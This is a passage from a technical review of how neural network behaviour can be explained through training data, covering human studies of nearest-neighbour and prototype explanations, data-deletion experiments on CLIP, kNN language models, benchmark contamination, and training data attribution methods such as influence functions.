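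People still liked having explanations. On average, participants said they would switch to a model without them only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

### Predicting the model's answer

In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label an image as related to baseball. Participants judged three blocks of 20 images and learned the classifier's answer after each image. In the last two blocks, one group also saw the four images closest to the test image in a map of the network's features.

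In the final block, the group shown neighbours correctly predicted 14.3 of the classifier's 20 answers, compared with 12.8 for the other group. The difference is statistically significant, but the classifier classified 14 of the 20 images correctly in every block, so someone who could recognize baseball and assumed the classifier was always right would have scored 14. The group shown neighbours scored about the same as that. Neighbours helped most when their classes matched the classifier's answer.

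Seeing neighbours also made people worse at judging the images themselves. The group shown neighbours correctly recognized whether an image was about baseball 98.9% of the time before seeing any, 92.4% in the next block and 93.4% in the last. The other group stayed at about 98%. The researchers had deliberately chosen images whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so the effect may be smaller with typical images. Still, the result suggests that using neighbours to explain a model's errors can make those errors harder to notice, because people may start to classify images as the model does.

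Borycki and colleagues showed people the prototype explanations for a network's two highest-scoring classes and asked which class the network had chosen. People were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55.0% on birds, where guessing would give 50%. The earlier bird results they compiled range from 51.5% for ProtoPNet, which is not significantly better than guessing, to 67.9% for LucidPPN, which treats colour separately.

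*DisParQ* (2026) describes a study in which 120 participants saw a prototype and predicted which of four regions in a new image the model would match to it. This tests whether people understand a single step of the model's calculation. It is closer than predicting the final answer to what someone needs to know when checking whether a prototype detects feet or grass.

### Naming the cause

Studies of heatmaps come closer to testing whether people can diagnose a fault, because the researchers planted the faults and knew what people should find. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on pictures of birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo forest. The network then classified pictures of the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the spurious correlation. The heatmaps correctly highlighted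 the background.

Heatmaps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared heatmaps of the same training image from two networks, one trained with the image's correct label and the other with the wrong one. The heatmaps looked much alike with every method they tried. A list of neighbours displays the labels, so a person could notice a wrong one, but a heatmap better shows where in the image the network found its evidence.

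In one study, 54 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. With the three kinds of heatmap, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds, and 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the model that relied on backgrounds did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

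In a follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some saw the training examples that influence functions ranked as most important for a prediction. Others saw heatmaps, scores for how much named concepts mattered, or only the predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other.

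Without a warning, no method led people to conclusively reject the faulty models. Those who saw influential training examples gave faulty and sound models the same median rating of 3, and the warning did not change this. People who saw only predictions gave the faulty models a 4, so the examples may have made people more cautious without helping them tell which model was faulty. Only people who received the warning and saw concept scores rejected the faulty models, giving them a median rating of 2.

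The lists of examples contained useful evidence. If an input included the spurious signal, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, more of the training examples ranked highest for a faulty model also included it. But someone has to choose an input with the tag and realize that the tag matters. In the baseball study, one participant concluded that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more to the classifier than bats and gloves, but the researchers did not test whether this was true.

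Several recent studies do not measure whether people catch wrong predictions. In *ProDG* (2026), people rated how similar the prototypes looked to the image and chose which of two explanations fitted it better. Michalski and colleagues asked people about the consistency of prototypes. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaces people with language models. It prompts them to act as study participants and gives them an AI's prediction with its two nearest neighbours. Their answers can stand in for human ones only where researchers have checked that the two agree.

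There is also little evidence from people who would use these explanations at work. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype models in medical imaging, found only two studies that tested explanations with people, only one of which involved clinicians. In that study, ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with its prototype explanations as well. This design can separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions, but it tests whether clinicians make better estimates, not whether they can explain the model's mistakes.

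None of these experiments asked people to use neighbours or prototypes to decide whether an error came from a wrong label, a missing kind of example or a misleading feature. Researchers could test whether people can do this by introducing each fault in turn, letting participants choose a repair, and retraining the model to see whether the error goes away.

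## Removing and adding similar training data: experiments on large models

If a model succeeds on an input because its training data contained similar examples, then deleting those examples and retraining should cause errors, and adding similar examples where they are missing should correct errors. Both experiments give stronger evidence than a list of nearest neighbours, but a null result can mislead, because the remaining data may contain substitutes for the deleted examples or the model may be unable to use the added ones.

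### Deleting the closest images

CLIP classifies sketches and paintings far better than earlier networks trained on ImageNet photographs. Its training data may explain this, since large web collections contain many sketches and paintings and ImageNet contains few. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images.

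The researchers measured the similarity of two images with CLIP's own representation. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the test sketches whose closest LAION image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate in LAION. Sketches without close matches may be inherently harder to classify, so they also deleted training images and retrained CLIP.

For each test sketch, the researchers found the closest ImageNet photograph and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the sketch. If the best ImageNet match for a sketch of a duck had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION image with a similarity to that sketch above 0.6. They then added ImageNet to the training data, so that each sketch's closest match was exactly as close as it would be for a network trained on ImageNet. They did the same for five other test sets, including ImageNet-R, which contains art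 and other renditions.

| Deleted from about 200 million training images | Number deleted | Accuracy, ordinary photographs | Accuracy, sketches | Accuracy, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Images close to the test sketches | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Images close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Images close to any of the six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

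CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell by 5.4 percentage points. Networks trained only on ImageNet that do equally well on photographs would score roughly 14% on sketches, so CLIP kept most of its advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches in the training data explain only a small part of that advantage.

The deletion matched the similarity of the closest neighbours, but not the number of other close neighbours. About 8.9 million of the remaining training images still had at least 90% of the similarity that the cutoff allowed, compared with only 131,000 in ImageNet.

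### Deleting a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, deleted images by style. They labelled 19,000 images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. To keep the groups clean, they accepted only images that the classifiers labelled with high confidence, which left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

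They then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images and tested it on cleaned versions of the usual test sets:

| Training data | Accuracy, natural images | Accuracy, renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The size of the training set cannot explain the difference, because all three sets were equally large. The relative loss was about the same for training sets ranging from 4 million to 57 million images.

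The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the first deletion left many drawings in the training data and the second removed them altogether. The researchers ran their new classifiers on the training data from the 2023 experiment and found that at least 6.4% of the images, more than 11 million, were still renditions. If the test image were a drawing of a duck, the first deletion would remove the drawings most like it, but leave drawings of geese, less similar drawings of ducks, and photographs of ducks. CLIP could learn from these what drawings look like and what ducks look like.

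CLIP therefore does not need near-copies of a test image, but it relies heavily on training images in the same style. The 2023 paper had left this possibility open, suggesting that CLIP might learn to recognize sketches of dogs from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. The diagnosis can so depend on whether researchers delete a few neighbours or the larger group to which they belong.

Natural images still helped somewhat with renditions. Models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions in their training data to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

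### When similar examples make errors more likely

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on photographs of all the test classes and sketches of only some of them, then tested it on sketches of the rest. Some training sets also included four other styles, such as paintings and clip art.

| Sketches in the training data | Photographs only | Photographs and four other styles |
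|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Some of the classes CLIP could choose from | 19.2% | 28.1% |
| Only classes CLIP could not choose | 27.1% | 36.9% |

Adding sketches of some of the possible answers slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP learned a shortcut of labelling any sketch as one of the classes it had already seen as sketches. This failure resembles the shortcut bias that Lippl and Stachenfeld derived from kernels. Adding sketches of classes outside the test, which could not create CLIP's shortcut, raised accuracy by about 8 points. These sketches came from another collection, so they may have differed in other ways too.

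The best result in the table is below the 44.3% that CLIP reached after training on sketches of the tested classes. New combinations of objects seem easier for CLIP than new combinations of object and style. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that CLIP did almost as well on pairs of objects that never appeared together in training as on pairs that did, if each object was common in the training data.

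### A language model that looks up similar text

Researchers can sometimes test the effect of added examples without retraining the model. In *Generalization through Memorization* (2019), Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues added a k-NN rule to an already trained language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word (or piece of a word). They ran the model over a large collection of text and, for every position, stored the model's representation of the preceding text together with the word that came next.

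To predict a new word, the system finds the k stored contexts closest to the current one. With d for the squared distance to a stored context, the neighbours give each word y the probability

p_kNN(y) = (sum of exp(−d) over neighbours followed by y) / (sum of exp(−d) over all neighbours)

This has the same form as Medin and Schaffer's model of human categorization. The system then mixes these probabilities with the language model's own:

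p(y) = λ p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y)

Suppose the text so far is "The duck's feet are" and the three closest stored contexts have squared distances of 1, 2 and 3. The words that followed them were "webbed", "orange" and "webbed". The three terms exp(−d) are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, so "webbed" gets (0.37 + 0.05)/0.55, or 0.76. With λ = 0.25, the mixture is:

| Next word | Language model alone | Neighbours | Mixture |
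|---|---|---|---|
| webbed | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| orange | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| wet | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 |

The neighbours change the most likely word from "orange" to "webbed". Their share of the final probability is known exactly, with 0.19 of the 0.34 coming from two stored sentences that a person can read. The network contributes the other 0.15, which remains unexplained.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured the benefit by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Storing the 103 million words of Wikipedia that a model had already been trained on lowered its perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12.

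A larger store helped more. A model trained on 100 million words had a perplexity of 19.59, and training on 3 billion words lowered this to 15.17. The first model reached 13.73 when it could look up the 3 billion words without training on them.

Some of the successes were easy to trace. In a passage about a New Zealand rugby team's tour, the language model gave the correct next word, "development", a probability of 0.12. The neighbours gave it 0.998, almost entirely because of one training sentence about the captain of the same team.

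### What the stored examples contribute

A lower perplexity does not prove that the model needed the stored examples. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) replaced the store with a second output layer that reads the network's last block at the same point as the k-NN search. The store had lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 19.10. The extra layer lowered it to 20.35, just over half the improvement, without looking up any text. Part of the benefit therefore came from combining predictions from two representations of the same context.

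Khandelwal and colleagues had also suggested that looking up text helps most with rare patterns, such as names and facts. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, found the opposite for rare words. They tested GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, on articles chosen to contain many rare words. Looking up text lowered overall perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68, but the gain came from common words. When the correct word occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the neighbours on average gave it a lower probability than the language model did.

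Most of the rare words that the system should have predicted were not among the neighbours. Their stored contexts lay far apart, with contexts of other words in between. A model can therefore store the right example and still fail to retrieve it, and someone looking at the list of neighbours would wrongly conclude that the data were missing.

### Lower perplexity without better reasoning

Perplexity averages over every word in a text, and most words take little reasoning to predict. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested whether the lower perplexity led to better answers. They used three language models that are now old: Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). One store held 610 million words and word pieces from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other held 200 million from mathematics textbooks.

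HotpotQA, one of the tests, asks questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Model and store | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, textbooks | HotpotQA score | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 alone | 10.63 | 7.90 | 22.7% | 14.8% |
| with general store | 9.74 | 8.75 | 22.5% | 12.1% |
| with mathematics store | 11.33 | 7.23 | 21.3% | 13.5% |
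| Llama 3 alone | 9.70 | 5.36 | 25.1% | 45.7% |
| with general store | 9.32 | 6.03 | 24.5% | 44.3% |
| with mathematics store | 10.37 | 5.22 | 24.6% | 45.6% |

The matching store always lowered perplexity and the other store always raised it. Even so, on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, scores fell in 35 of 36 comparisons across three models and both stores. Most of the falls were smaller than one percentage point, so the safer conclusion is that the stores did not help, rather than that they did serious harm. Results on the other reasoning tests were mixed, with a few small gains.

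The stores helped more often on simpler tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, but they could raise accuracy even when the neighbours were irrelevant. The mathematics textbooks raised Llama 2's accuracy on one set of film reviews from 79.7% to 82.6%. When Geng and colleagues inspected a review that the textbooks had helped to classify, they found that the retrieved passages had nothing to do with it and just happened to be followed by positive words.

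The errors show that similar contexts can require different next words. One question listed three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and asked for the number of instruments. The retrieved contexts were each followed by a number, but the numbers were 10, 10 and 14, and the system answered 10 instead of 11. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, it answered Asda instead of Tesco, because "supermarket giant" had preceded "Asda" in a news story. Without retrieval, the language models had answered both questions correctly.

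### When the right answer is always among the neighbours

These failures might have occurred because the search missed the useful text. To rule this out, Geng and colleagues built new stores from the tests, including both questions and answers, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours. The baseline scores match those of Llama 3.

| Test | Language model alone | Right answer always among the neighbours |
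|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 55.8% | 95.6% |
| Natural Questions (questions typed into a search engine) | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| HotpotQA | 25.1% | 49.9% |

Perplexity fell from over 100 to below 10 on all three tests, but the system still earned only about half of the available score on two of them. Geng and colleagues conclude that poor retrieval cannot fully explain the reasoning failures.

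That is right, and the experiment also shows that missing information mattered a great deal, since supplying it roughly doubled two of the scores. It does not show that the remaining errors were failures to combine facts, because the store contained the finished answers and the system only had to copy them. The scores were also similar on HotpotQA, which needs two facts, and Natural Questions, which usually needs one. Both tests require a written answer, scored by its overlap with the correct words, while OpenBookQA is multiple-choice. This difference in format could explain much of the gap between OpenBookQA's 95.6% and the other scores.

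Some of the errors may also come from the mixing formula. Suppose the language model gives a wrong word a probability of 0.6 and the right word 0.05. With λ = 0.3, the highest value that Geng and colleagues considered in their main experiments, the right word's probability rises only to 0.34 even if every neighbour has the right word. The wrong word is still more likely, at 0.42. The researchers searched for a better λ on two of the tests and ended up near zero, but they used the general store, whose neighbours were often misleading. The best λ for a store full of correct answers could be much higher.

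To isolate reasoning, an experiment would have to supply the necessary facts without the answer, and check that the model had found them.

### Finding the facts and using them

Newer experiments come closer to this by putting the facts in the model's input. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on problems they could solve in a short version. With longer inputs, the models sometimes failed even though they could still retrieve all the evidence exactly. Much of the decline occurred within the first 7,000 tokens. Missing facts or a lack of the basic ability to combine them cannot explain these failures, since the models had both the facts and the ability in the short version.

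*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) compared questions for which a model had found the relevant facts with questions for which it had not. On RuleTaker, a test of logical deduction, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters was right 71% of the time when it had found the facts and 15% when it had not. On BoxTracker, the figures were 55% and 36%, so even with the facts the model did little better than guessing, which would give about 50%. Because the comparison is observational, these gaps could arise because some questions make it harder both to find the facts and to reason from them, though this explanation is unlikely according to the paper.

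Later work suggests that the problem persists. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) found that models still made errors when they received every concept they needed. They often cited relevant evidence and then followed a generic solution that did not use it. In *CL-bench Life* (2026), which tests models on messy material from everyday life, most failures came from misusing information in the input. The tested models included Claude Opus 4.6, which is much stronger than the models in the 2024 experiment.

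### Training on reworded test questions

Researchers can also add similar examples to the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied semantic duplicates, training examples that are worded differently from a test question but teach the model how to solve it. They fine-tuned the language model Olmo 3 on versions of half the questions in each test and tested it on the other half. The tests were MuSR, which covers reasoning about stories, and MBPP, which covers programming. HumanEval, a separate programming test, served as a control for MBPP.

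| Added training data | MuSR, unseen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies of the other half | 87.3% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates of the other half | 86.2% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Most similar texts that were not duplicates | 68.6% | 48.8% | 53.1% |

The HumanEval column applies only to models fine-tuned for MBPP. Training on semantic duplicates helped with questions that had no duplicates, while training on texts that were only similar helped little. On a third test, which used logic puzzles, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and one kind made the model worse.

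For MuSR, the contrast between duplicates and similar texts is less clear than it looks. The closest texts in the training data had a similarity of only about 0.4, and none was a problem of the same kind. The duplicates also came with worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which may explain some of the gain.

A smaller amount of duplicate data also raised accuracy. The researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates, four for each duplicated question, a rate they based on the real training data. Olmo 3 and two Qwen models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of MuSR than after training on ordinary examples alone. Olmo 3 did not improve on a detective-story test meant to show whether the gain carried over, but it was close to guessing on that test from the start.

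The study also shows that a search for neighbours can miss semantic duplicates if it checks only the closest text. For 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, at least one of the 100 most similar texts in Olmo 3's training data was a semantic duplicate. The single most similar text was a duplicate for only 28% of the problems.

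## Attributing a language model's output to its training data

Deleting training examples and retraining measures their effect directly, but nobody can retrain a large language model once for every training document. Training data attribution estimates the effect by scoring how much each training example contributed to a given output. Most of these scores look like terms in a kernel model. They multiply the similarity between a training example and the new input by numbers that reflect how badly the model fits each. The methods differ mainly in how they measure similarity, and this difference alone can produce almost unrelated rankings of the same documents.

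### The output layer as a kernel model

As before, write a network's output as f(x) = w · φ(x), with weights w on the last hidden layer φ(x). Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved that w is a weighted sum of the training examples' hidden layers under two conditions. Training must include a penalty λ‖w‖² on these weights, and it must end at a point where the gradient with respect to w is zero. With n training examples, this means that

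(1/n) Σ ℓ′_i φ(x_i) + 2λw = 0

where ℓ′_i is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the model's output. Solving for w gives

f(x) = Σ a_i φ(x_i) · φ(x), with a_i = −ℓ′_i / (2λn)

Yeh and colleagues call each term a representer value. It is large only if the training example resembles x and the model still fits that example imperfectly. With squared error, the coefficients are proportional to y_i − f(x_i), as in kernel ridge regression.

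Negative terms can be as informative as positive ones. In one case, a network misclassified an antelope as a deer. Many of the training images that most lowered the antelope score showed an antelope with another animal and were labelled as the other animal. A list of the nearest deer images would not have revealed this labelling problem.

Most existing networks do not meet the two conditions exactly, so Yeh and colleagues refit the output layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the network's own outputs. On CIFAR-10, refitting took less than a minute, and the new outputs correlated almost perfectly with the old ones. Yeh and colleagues also flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse photographs. Checking the examples in order, from the largest coefficient to the smallest, uncovered as many wrong labels as influence functions did.

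The sum is exact, but it treats φ as given even though the same training examples also shaped the hidden layers. The 2021 survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* names this as a drawback compared with influence functions, which use the whole model. The survey also suggests that the method could count as a built-in explanation, because the method needs a specially trained last layer.

### Gradient similarity and influence functions

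Gradient similarity covers all the weights. A training step of size η on example z changes the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), so it lowers the loss on a query q by about η∇ℓ(q) · ∇ℓ(z). By the chain rule, this score equals

η × ℓ′(q) × [∇f(q) · ∇f(z)] × ℓ′(z)

The part in square brackets is the neural tangent kernel. A method called TracIn adds up such scores at several points during training.

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. Suppose the trained weights minimize the average loss, and z then gets a small extra weight ε. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum too, which means that the weights shift by about −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the loss on q rises by about

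(1/n) ∇ℓ(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The factor H⁻¹ accounts for the other examples. It shrinks the effect of z in directions that many of them also determine, since they can replace z.

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, split these methods into similarity and loss terms. Adding hidden-state similarity for comparison gives:

| Method | Similarity | Loss terms |
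|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity | φ(q) · φ(z) | none |
| Representer points | φ(q) · φ(z) | training example only |
| Gradient similarity | ∇f(q) · ∇f(z) | query and training example |
| Influence functions | ∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(z) | query and training example |

A small example shows how much the choice matters. As before, u is +1 for a water background and v is +1 for webbed feet. The training data contain five waterbirds on water, four landbirds on land and one waterbird on land. Ridge regression on u and v with λ = 1 gives f = 0.14u + 0.81v. The new bird has webbed feet and stands at the water's edge (u = 0), so the model's output for it is 0.81.

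| Training bird | Its term in the sum | Estimated fall in output if removed | Actual fall after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine typical birds | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| The waterbird on land | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.333 |

The terms are the representer values, and they add up to 0.81. Gradient similarity, applied to the output with a step size of 1, gives the same values. These values overstate the effect of removing a typical bird by a factor of about 17, because the other eight can replace it. The influence function, in the middle column, is accurate for the typical birds but underestimates the effect of removing the waterbird on land by a factor of three, because its formula assumes a small change and removing the only bird that separates webbing from water is a large one.

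### Path kernels

Domingos's theorem extends gradient similarity from a single moment to the whole of training. In the limit of very small steps, the final output is

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σ ∫ ℓ′_i(t) K_t(x, x_i) dt

where f₀ is the untrained network and K_t is the tangent kernel at time t. To make this look like a kernel model, Domingos defines K(x, x_i) as the integral of K_t alone. The coefficient a_i is then the average of −ℓ′_i over training, with more weight on the moments when the network treated x and x_i as similar. Those weights depend on x, which is why the coefficients change with the input. Domingos argues that they still play a similar role to those of an ordinary kernel machine.

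The difference matters because nearly any function can be written as Σ a_i(x) K(x, x_i) if the coefficients can vary freely with x. For example, setting a_i(x) = f(x)/(nK(x, x_i)) works wherever the kernel is not zero. The theorem is informative because its terms follow the actual course of training, not because of the form of the sum. The theorem also gives no fixed measure of an example's importance. In an ordinary kernel model, one can rank the coefficients once to look for suspicious examples, but here the ranking has to be recalculated for every input. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) calls it an open question whether path kernels form a broader class of models than kernel machines.

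In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) require a kernel machine's coefficients not to depend on the input x. They prove that a network trained with steps of ordinary size equals a sum of such machines, one for each training step. If the loss derivative ℓ′_i never changes during training, the sum reduces to a single kernel machine.

They meet this condition for classifiers by treating the network's output as the logarithm of each class's probability. The loss is then minus the output for the correct class, so its derivative with respect to that output is always −1. But this only moves the effect of how well the network fits an example into the kernel, since the logarithm's gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. The kernel also treats training examples differently from other inputs, and the untrained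 network must give the same output for every input. Bell and colleagues calculated the kernel for small image networks almost exactly.

Domingos had left other training methods as an open problem. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to training on random batches, including with Adam, a widely used method that rescales the gradients. The extended formula describes the expected output, with an error proportional to the step size. The proof assumes smooth networks, which excludes those with ReLU units. The extension brings the theory closer to real training, but storing every step of a large language model's training is impractical, so TracIn's few saved checkpoints are a rough substitute.

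### Assumptions that fail in large networks

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Researchers rarely train language models that far, and H often has zero or negative eigenvalues. They usually apply damping, which adds a constant to the diagonal of H so that it has an inverse. According to earlier work cited in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), the formula no longer estimates the effect of removing an example after such fixes.

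The effect of removing one example is also hard to measure, for the same reasons as in the tests on image networks. Retraining can change the output even when the data stays the same, and similar examples can replace the missing one. Removing ten documents that state the same fact could stop a model from reproducing it, even if removing any one of them changes nothing.

Size is another obstacle. A model with 100 million weights has gradients with 100 million entries, and H has the square of that number. Researchers therefore compress the gradients with random projections and approximate H. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions:

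- GradSim leaves H out, which makes it plain gradient similarity.
- TrackStar estimates H from products of the compressed gradients.
- K-FAC approximates H layer by layer, using two smaller matrices for each layer. It assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs.

Another common shortcut is to use only the last layer's gradients. In the 2022 paper, Yeh and colleagues found that this can make the scores much less useful. The network tends to use its last layer in similar ways for different training examples, so many examples get large scores that cancel one another out. In a small network that sorted news articles by topic, the average similarity between two examples' gradients was 0.23 in the last layer and 0.035 in the first.

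They then removed the examples that seemed to support each prediction most and retrained the network. The prediction for the correct topic fell by an average of 0.077 when the scores came from the first layer, but by only 0.016 when they came from the last. They caution that this result may not hold for models that generate text.

### Cheap measures of similarity

Some methods don't use gradients. Hidden-state similarity compares the model's own activations for two texts, much like a nearest-neighbour search inside a classifier. Text embeddings make the same comparison using a separate model trained to represent meaning. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, compares only the words. It gives more weight to rare shared words and corrects for document length.

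In an early comparison, hidden states worked much better than gradient methods. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and checked whether the highest-scoring training example for each test question belonged to the same category as the question, such as the same emotion or type of arithmetic problem. The gradient methods were plain gradient similarity and two approximations of influence functions.

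| Task | Llama 2, gradient methods | Llama 2, hidden states | Mistral, gradient methods | Mistral, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 27–33% | 88.5% | 36–44% | 92.2% |
| Sentence changes | 14–39% | 100% | 32–54% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 98–99% | 100% | 94–96% | 100% |

Li and colleagues attribute the gradient methods' poor results to errors in approximating H⁻¹, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the fact that a large change in the weights need not change the model's behaviour much. But the test also assumes that the influential examples are those from the same category. Hidden states are good at grouping texts by category, so comparing them would do well on this test even if other examples had influenced the output more. The gradient methods often retrieved examples from other categories, but this doesn't establish that those examples had no influence.

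### How far twelve methods agree

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026), Loris Schoenegger and Benjamin Roth compared attribution methods with one another instead of with an assumed right answer. They tested four gradient methods, three methods based on the model's internal states, two text-embedding models and three measures of word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five tasks, including mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. For each of the 35 fine-tuned models, they compared the methods' scores on 1,000 training documents.

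Methods from different families agreed weakly, and the rankings from gradients and text embeddings were practically uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth also tested how often one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, only the pair of word overlap and text embeddings exceeded 65%. The pattern was similar for all the models and tasks.

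Within families, how well the methods agree depends on the measure. The gradient methods represented documents similarly and predicted one another's pairwise choices well, but their full rankings were often only weakly correlated. Only the two embedding models agreed well on every measure. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more without agreeing on the whole ranking.

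That conclusion is puzzling, because a full ranking consists of pairwise choices. Kendall's τ, one of their measures of correlation, is the share of pairs that two methods rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Predicting 75% of the pairs should therefore correspond to a τ of about 0.5 or −0.5. The likely explanation is that the prediction test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative. Two methods with reversed rankings then count as agreeing, while positive and negative correlations cancel out in the average. Schoenegger and Roth suggest replacing a method that needs a lot of computation with one from the same family that needs less, but anyone who does so should check that the substitute does not reverse the ranking.

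They also read the top five documents from four of the methods. BM25 often matched phrases from prompt templates that recurred throughout the data. Gradients tended to group examples by the kind of response. In one reading-comprehension case, the top five documents by gradients all had answers saying that information was missing, while text embeddings also found a passage on the same subject as the question. Some lists mixed refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cut-off date. A document can therefore be close by gradients but distant by text embeddings, or the reverse.

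### Training with and without the responsible text

To find out which attribution methods are right, researchers need to know which training text produced a behaviour. In an experiment also published in November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues controlled this by training small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text, then training others after removing every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical pattern. They did the same for facts, removing the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and some that mentioned only one.

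The grammar tests used pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. On the factual tests, it had to choose the right answer from a list under three different wordings. The researchers then kept only the cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed text probably explains those failures.

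For each case, five million or more training sentences were ranked by how much more each influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. For the largest models, the table gives the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the pattern or fact. K-FAC was the best influence method for all four patterns, and TrackStar was the best for both sets of facts. GradSim was consistently the weakest.

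| Pattern or fact | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, text removed | Top ten, best influence method | Top ten, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | lower |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% | lower |
| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% | about the same |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | lower |
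| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | lower |

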